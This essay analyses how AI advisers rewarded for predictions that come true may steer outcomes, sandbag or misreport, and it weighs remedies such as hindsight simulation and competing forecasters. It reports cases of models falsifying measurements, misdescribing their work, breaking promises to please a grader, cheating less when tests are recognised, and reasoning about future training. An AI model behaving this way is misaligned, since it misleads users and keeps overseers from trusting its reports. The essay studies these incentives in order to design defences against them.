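Suppose the salesperson's firm buys an AI system that recommends a sales plan each quarter and predicts how much the plan will sell. Her manager follows the recommendation, and the developer trains the system with a reward that rises as sales come closer to the prediction. The human cases suggest what this training would produce. The argument has four premises:

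1. The adviser has information that its overseer lacks.
2. Its advice influences what happens next.
3. Its reward depends on how closely the outcome agrees with the advice.
4. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

If all four hold, training will tend to produce an adviser that makes cautious claims and steers outcomes toward its predictions. If the adviser also reports the results, its reports will tend to be too favourable.

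The adviser can steer without making a false prediction. If the matching reward from the earlier example were given in points, the adviser would average 960 by recommending the steady accounts and 500 by recommending the large customer who may not buy. So it would recommend the steady accounts and predict their sales honestly, and the firm would lose 15 sales on average.

A proper scoring rule does not solve this problem. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, and a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest prediction scores 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

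If the manager chooses between plans, the adviser can gain by lying about the plan it wants him to reject. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. One plan has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the manager picks whichever has the higher predicted chance. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, an honest prediction scores −0.69 on average if he picks the better plan and −0.56 if he picks the worse one, because the worse plan's failure is easier to predict. The adviser therefore scores higher by claiming that the better plan has a 20% chance. The manager then picks the worse plan, which the adviser predicted honestly, and the false prediction is never tested.

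### Testing the premises

An adviser is useful largely because it has information that the user lacks, but it may have much less information about its own ability. The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested expected to succeed far more often than they did, so caution would have to come from later training.

Predictions can influence people even when they aren't based on any analysis. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, participants could take Box B alone or both boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. In the five-round experiment described earlier, the supposed AI did not analyse any of the participants and its predictions were fixed, yet their accuracy across all 201 participants rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

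The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a reason to take both next time. They may have been responding to the money more than to the AI's authority. The single-round studies give better evidence of authority. In one, 41% of participants gave up the certain $1 when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. An adviser has a more direct influence than these predictors did if people carry out its recommendations.

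Developers decide whether to reward an AI adviser when events match its advice. They might do so because matches are easy to count, whereas the value of advice is often hard to measure. The prediction therefore applies only if developers choose this reward, which they can avoid.

Training can turn an occasional habit into a common one within a few rounds. Suppose the adviser recommends the steady accounts in 10% of its replies at first, and each round of training makes a reply more common in proportion to its reward. If recommending the steady accounts earns 960 points on average and other recommendations earn 500, the steady accounts make up 18% of recommendations after one round and 74% after five. Real training methods adjust models differently, but they also make high-scoring replies more common.

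The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, makes a similar calculation. It predicts whether a trait will spread from how strongly it correlates with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the equation to predict changes in a language model's internal features during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become more or less common, although features with similar correlations could change by different amounts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait spread.

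Training can also make a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader, the program that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

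| | Grader rewards finishing tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Later version broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. This supports the premise that training tends to strengthen what earns reward. But in Tan and colleagues' experiments, one small model never learned to give up on hard questions, even though its reward favoured doing so.

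There is also evidence that models give favourable reports of their own work. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions to test problems, claiming to have used numbers that differed from those in its code by enough to matter. That study took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. Neither case involved a reward for advice that came true, so both show only that models sometimes misreport.

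### Forecasts that change the event

Researchers noticed the problem of self-fulfilling AI forecasts before today's advisers existed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then earns its full reward for accuracy.

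One remedy from earlier work is to score a prediction against what would have happened if nobody had read it. A developer could approximate this by withholding a random sample of predictions and scoring only those. The method suits stock forecasts better than recommendations, because a plan nobody sees produces no sales to compare with the prediction.

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could keep such forecasts honest when people do read them. They count a forecast as honest if the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The table applies the Brier score to their formula for how readers react. A lower loss is better for the AI.

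| Predicted chance of a run | Actual chance after readers react | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The three honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score treats 10% and 90% as equally good, although the bank would probably survive after the first and collapse after the second. The AI scores best by predicting a run with certainty. This forecast overstates the probability by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes the outcome more predictable.

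Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an event has only two possible outcomes, and there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects it, a developer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But getting very close requires stakes that vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI trained on such a rule could become much worse at forecasting wherever the stakes are low. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest honest forecast, so the developer would have to know which outcome was better.

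With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can offer the same guarantee. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the forecaster's belief, on average, by about as much as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The simulations were simple and assumed the Brier score, so they do not show how large the errors would be in practice.

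Changing how the system learns may work better than changing the score. A developer can treat each observed outcome as fixed and train the system to predict it, without rewarding the system for having influenced it. In the bank example, a first forecast of 30% leads to a 24.6% chance of a run. If the system then forecasts 24.6%, the chance falls to about 19.5%, and with more rounds the forecast settles at 10%. But if the first forecast is 70%, it settles at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and the system has not chosen between them, but the bank's risk of a run depends on the first forecast.

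Reinforcement learning on real outcomes would also reward a system for influencing events, because forecasts that made events more predictable would score higher. Hudson points out that steering could also arise without such training. A system might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep the versions with the best records, including some that had steered events. A system trained only on historical data might also start steering once it is used where its predictions can affect events.

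### How an AI system differs from an employee

A developer can copy a model and run it a hundred times on the same task, which no Soviet planner could do with a factory. If a program can check the answers, the developer can measure what the model can do without asking it for a forecast. This removes much of the information advantage that made sandbagging possible. But nobody can rerun a business quarter to see how customers would have responded to a different plan.

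Tests also measure only how a model behaves during tests, and models sometimes deliberately perform below their ability on them. Cheating can also depend on the setting. In one of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Developers therefore need some evidence from ordinary use.

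An AI system does not get tired and has no career to protect, so it lacks some human reasons for forecasting low. The salesperson who forecast 90 units stopped there to save effort. But the adviser's preference for the steady accounts does not depend on effort, because the adviser loses points when customers are unpredictable. A developer who penalizes the system for using computing time would also give it something like effort to save.

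A developer also sets the whole training reward, whereas an employer's bonus competes with an employee's other motives. This could make well-designed formulas work better for AI than for people. Soviet planners kept changing their rates, but a developer can keep a formula fixed throughout training. But a badly designed reward would also meet less resistance. In budget experiments, many people accepted less money to be honest, whereas the models that Tan and colleagues trained gave up correct answers when only accurate confidence earned points.

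A model can game a reward without intending to, because training can make high-scoring replies more common without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system can act as if it were still pursuing its training reward long after training and the reward have ended. Intention probably does affect how far gaming spreads. A model that has only learned to recommend steady accounts may do nothing unusual when it advises on hospital budgets, while one that reasons about its grader could look for a new way to score well there.

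### Does the ratchet effect need a system that cares about later rewards?

An AI system could learn to hold back good results without caring about the future, if training credits today's behaviour with later rewards. In the two-year example, selling 100 units in the first year instead of 95 leaves the salesperson $10 better off that year but $15 worse off over both years. Training that counted only the current year's reward would favour selling 100 units, while counting both years would favour selling 95.

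The example also assumes that selling takes effort. If it took the system none, the system would earn $225 over the two years by selling 100 units in the first, and $200 by stopping at 95, so it would have no reason to hold back under this bonus. It would have a reason if it were paid only for reaching each target, because sales beyond the target would earn nothing and would raise the next one.

A system trained only on current rewards might still hold back if it reasoned about what training would do to it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally did this unprompted during standard tests that did not mention training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in its decision. The blog post *training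 agents on the aftermath of their actions* also cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions of themselves.

Højmark and Newman found that GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They did not find the ratchet effect, and they do not report that the model hid good results to keep a target low. Their best guess is that its reasoning grew out of its attention to graders and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, training on current rewards alone could produce a system that takes later training into account, so scoring each task separately would not be enough to rule out the ratchet effect.

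### Judging advice after seeing its consequences

Developers can reward an adviser for helping the user instead of for making predictions that come true. *RLHS* tested a version of this idea with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask which ones had it.

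In ordinary training on human feedback, an evaluator rates a chatbot's conversation with a customer before anyone knows how the purchase turned out. The chatbot can improve its rating by telling the customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing the result. The simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so exaggerating no longer helps. In theory, this holds even if the simulation contains errors, as long as the chatbot's claims cannot influence those errors.

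The researchers measured how much each customer benefited on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8. Satisfaction rose during training under both immediate feedback and hindsight simulation, but the average benefit fell below zero under immediate feedback and rose under hindsight simulation.

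They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who made shopping decisions using answers that the chatbots had generated beforehand.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
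| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The result is strong for a simple purchase with a clear requirement, but the researchers acknowledge that advice with a longer chain of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

An adviser scored on whether events match its advice has different incentives from one scored on whether users end up better off. Suppose a chatbot tells every customer to buy nothing and predicts that they will spend nothing. If they follow the advice, every prediction comes true, but no customer benefits. A chatbot that recommends a television with a 70% chance of suiting the customer will be wrong more often, but may help much more.

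A benefit measure can still miss harm from excessive caution. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further about the products, so their later ratings could not show that the chatbot had talked them out of buying a good television. The benefit score counts this as a loss compared with a good purchase, but calculating it requires knowing what the customer needed and what every product offered, and in real life the developer often knows neither.

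### Which human remedies carry over

Jensen's remedy of paying for results, whatever the forecast, carries over well to AI advisers in principle. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some special cases, a scheme gives an adviser no reason to make a bad recommendation only if it works like giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's result. Suppose each share pays one point for every unit sold, and the developer offers shares at 90 points, 91 points, 92 points and so on. An adviser that expects 105 sales buys every share priced below 105 points, which reveals its forecast. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the plan that sells the most.

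This scheme resembles the menu of pay plans that a firm can offer a salesperson. It requires the developer to measure the principal's benefit in numbers, which is easier for sales than for medical or political advice. The scheme is a theoretical result and appears not to have been tested on a language model. Hindsight simulation is the nearest test, since it rewarded a judgement of the result and gave no bonus for an accurate prediction.

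Weitzman's approach of rewarding both the forecast and the result also works for some AI systems. The small models that Tan and colleagues trained generally kept answering when a correct answer was worth enough compared with an accurate forecast. But those models were forecasting their own answers. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when an adviser recommends actions in the world, the developer cannot strictly reward accurate forecasts of anything beyond the recommended action's expected benefit without distorting the recommendation. A developer who also wanted to know the chance of a disaster would have to get that forecast another way.

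A developer could train one model to recommend plans and score a separate model on how accurately it predicts their results, much as firms ask an analyst for the forecast. This works only if the forecasting model cannot influence which plan the manager chooses. If he uses its predictions to choose, the scoring rewards it, too, for steering him toward the most predictable plan.

Hudson's solution is to have two forecasting models compete, with each model's reward equal to its own score minus the other's. In the earlier example, the manager chooses between plans with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. If he believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, he still chooses the better plan when one model understates its chance at 20% and the other correctly gives 50%. The model that understated the chance then scores 0.22 less than the other on average. Steering him to the 25% plan, whose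 outcome is easier to predict, would not help either model, because it would raise both scores equally.

In a simple simulated environment, Hudson found that training models in this way made their predictions more accurate and improved the manager's choices. The training also removed steering that models had already learned, and worked faster than removing the original incentive. The main proofs assume that both models know the true probabilities, so two copies with the same blind spot could both mislead the manager. A developer would do better to use models with different training or information.

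Even a forecaster who isn't responsible for delivering a result may be able to influence it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal betting market on whether a product will launch could reward employees for sabotaging the launch. They identify scoring rules that avoid this problem but cost the principal more. The extra cost may matter less for AI, because a developer can create reward points for free.

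Setting targets from peers' results is harder to apply to AI. If every peer is a copy of the same model, a habit of holding back will lower all their results together, so comparing them won't reveal it. The developer would need to compare different models doing similar work, and no one appears to have directly tested this remedy for the ratchet effect in AI.

Promising not to raise a target could be easier with AI than with people. A developer can fix the targets before training begins, and a system that learns only from its rewards doesn't have to believe the promise, though a model that reasons about its future training, as GLM-5.3 sometimes does, would have to. Nobody seems to have tested whether such promises change what models do.

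Letting a superior refuse a low budget worked when the superior knew roughly what was possible. An AI's overseer could learn this by rerunning the model on similar tasks, and could then reject forecasts far below the model's record. The overseer would also need some tasks that the model could not distinguish from ordinary work. Developers' experiments have already compared models' forecasts with their results, but they did not use the comparison to bargain over a target.

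All of these remedies depend on someone knowing what happened. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that any bonus for an AI agent must depend on verified outcomes, because "an unverified bonus is a transfer". In Su's model, an agent earns a bonus for each success it claims. If nobody checks, it earns the most by claiming success every time, so the bonus gives it no reason to do the work.

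In Su's simulations of 3,000 tasks each, the rate of gaming fell from 33.3% to 11.5% under a system of checks, reviews and adjustable resources. This is weak evidence about real models, because Su programmed how the simulated agents responded to incentives. In a separate experiment with two real language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that just telling a model that honest work will earn a bonus will change its behaviour.

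Verification needs information that the adviser cannot influence. Ofgem's scheme failed partly because companies could influence the estimate it judged them against. An AI adviser that supplies its own sales figures, or chooses which customers to survey, could do the same. A second model could check the figures, but its reward should not rise when the adviser appears to succeed. Otherwise it would have the same reason to overlook false reports that local Soviet party leaders had.
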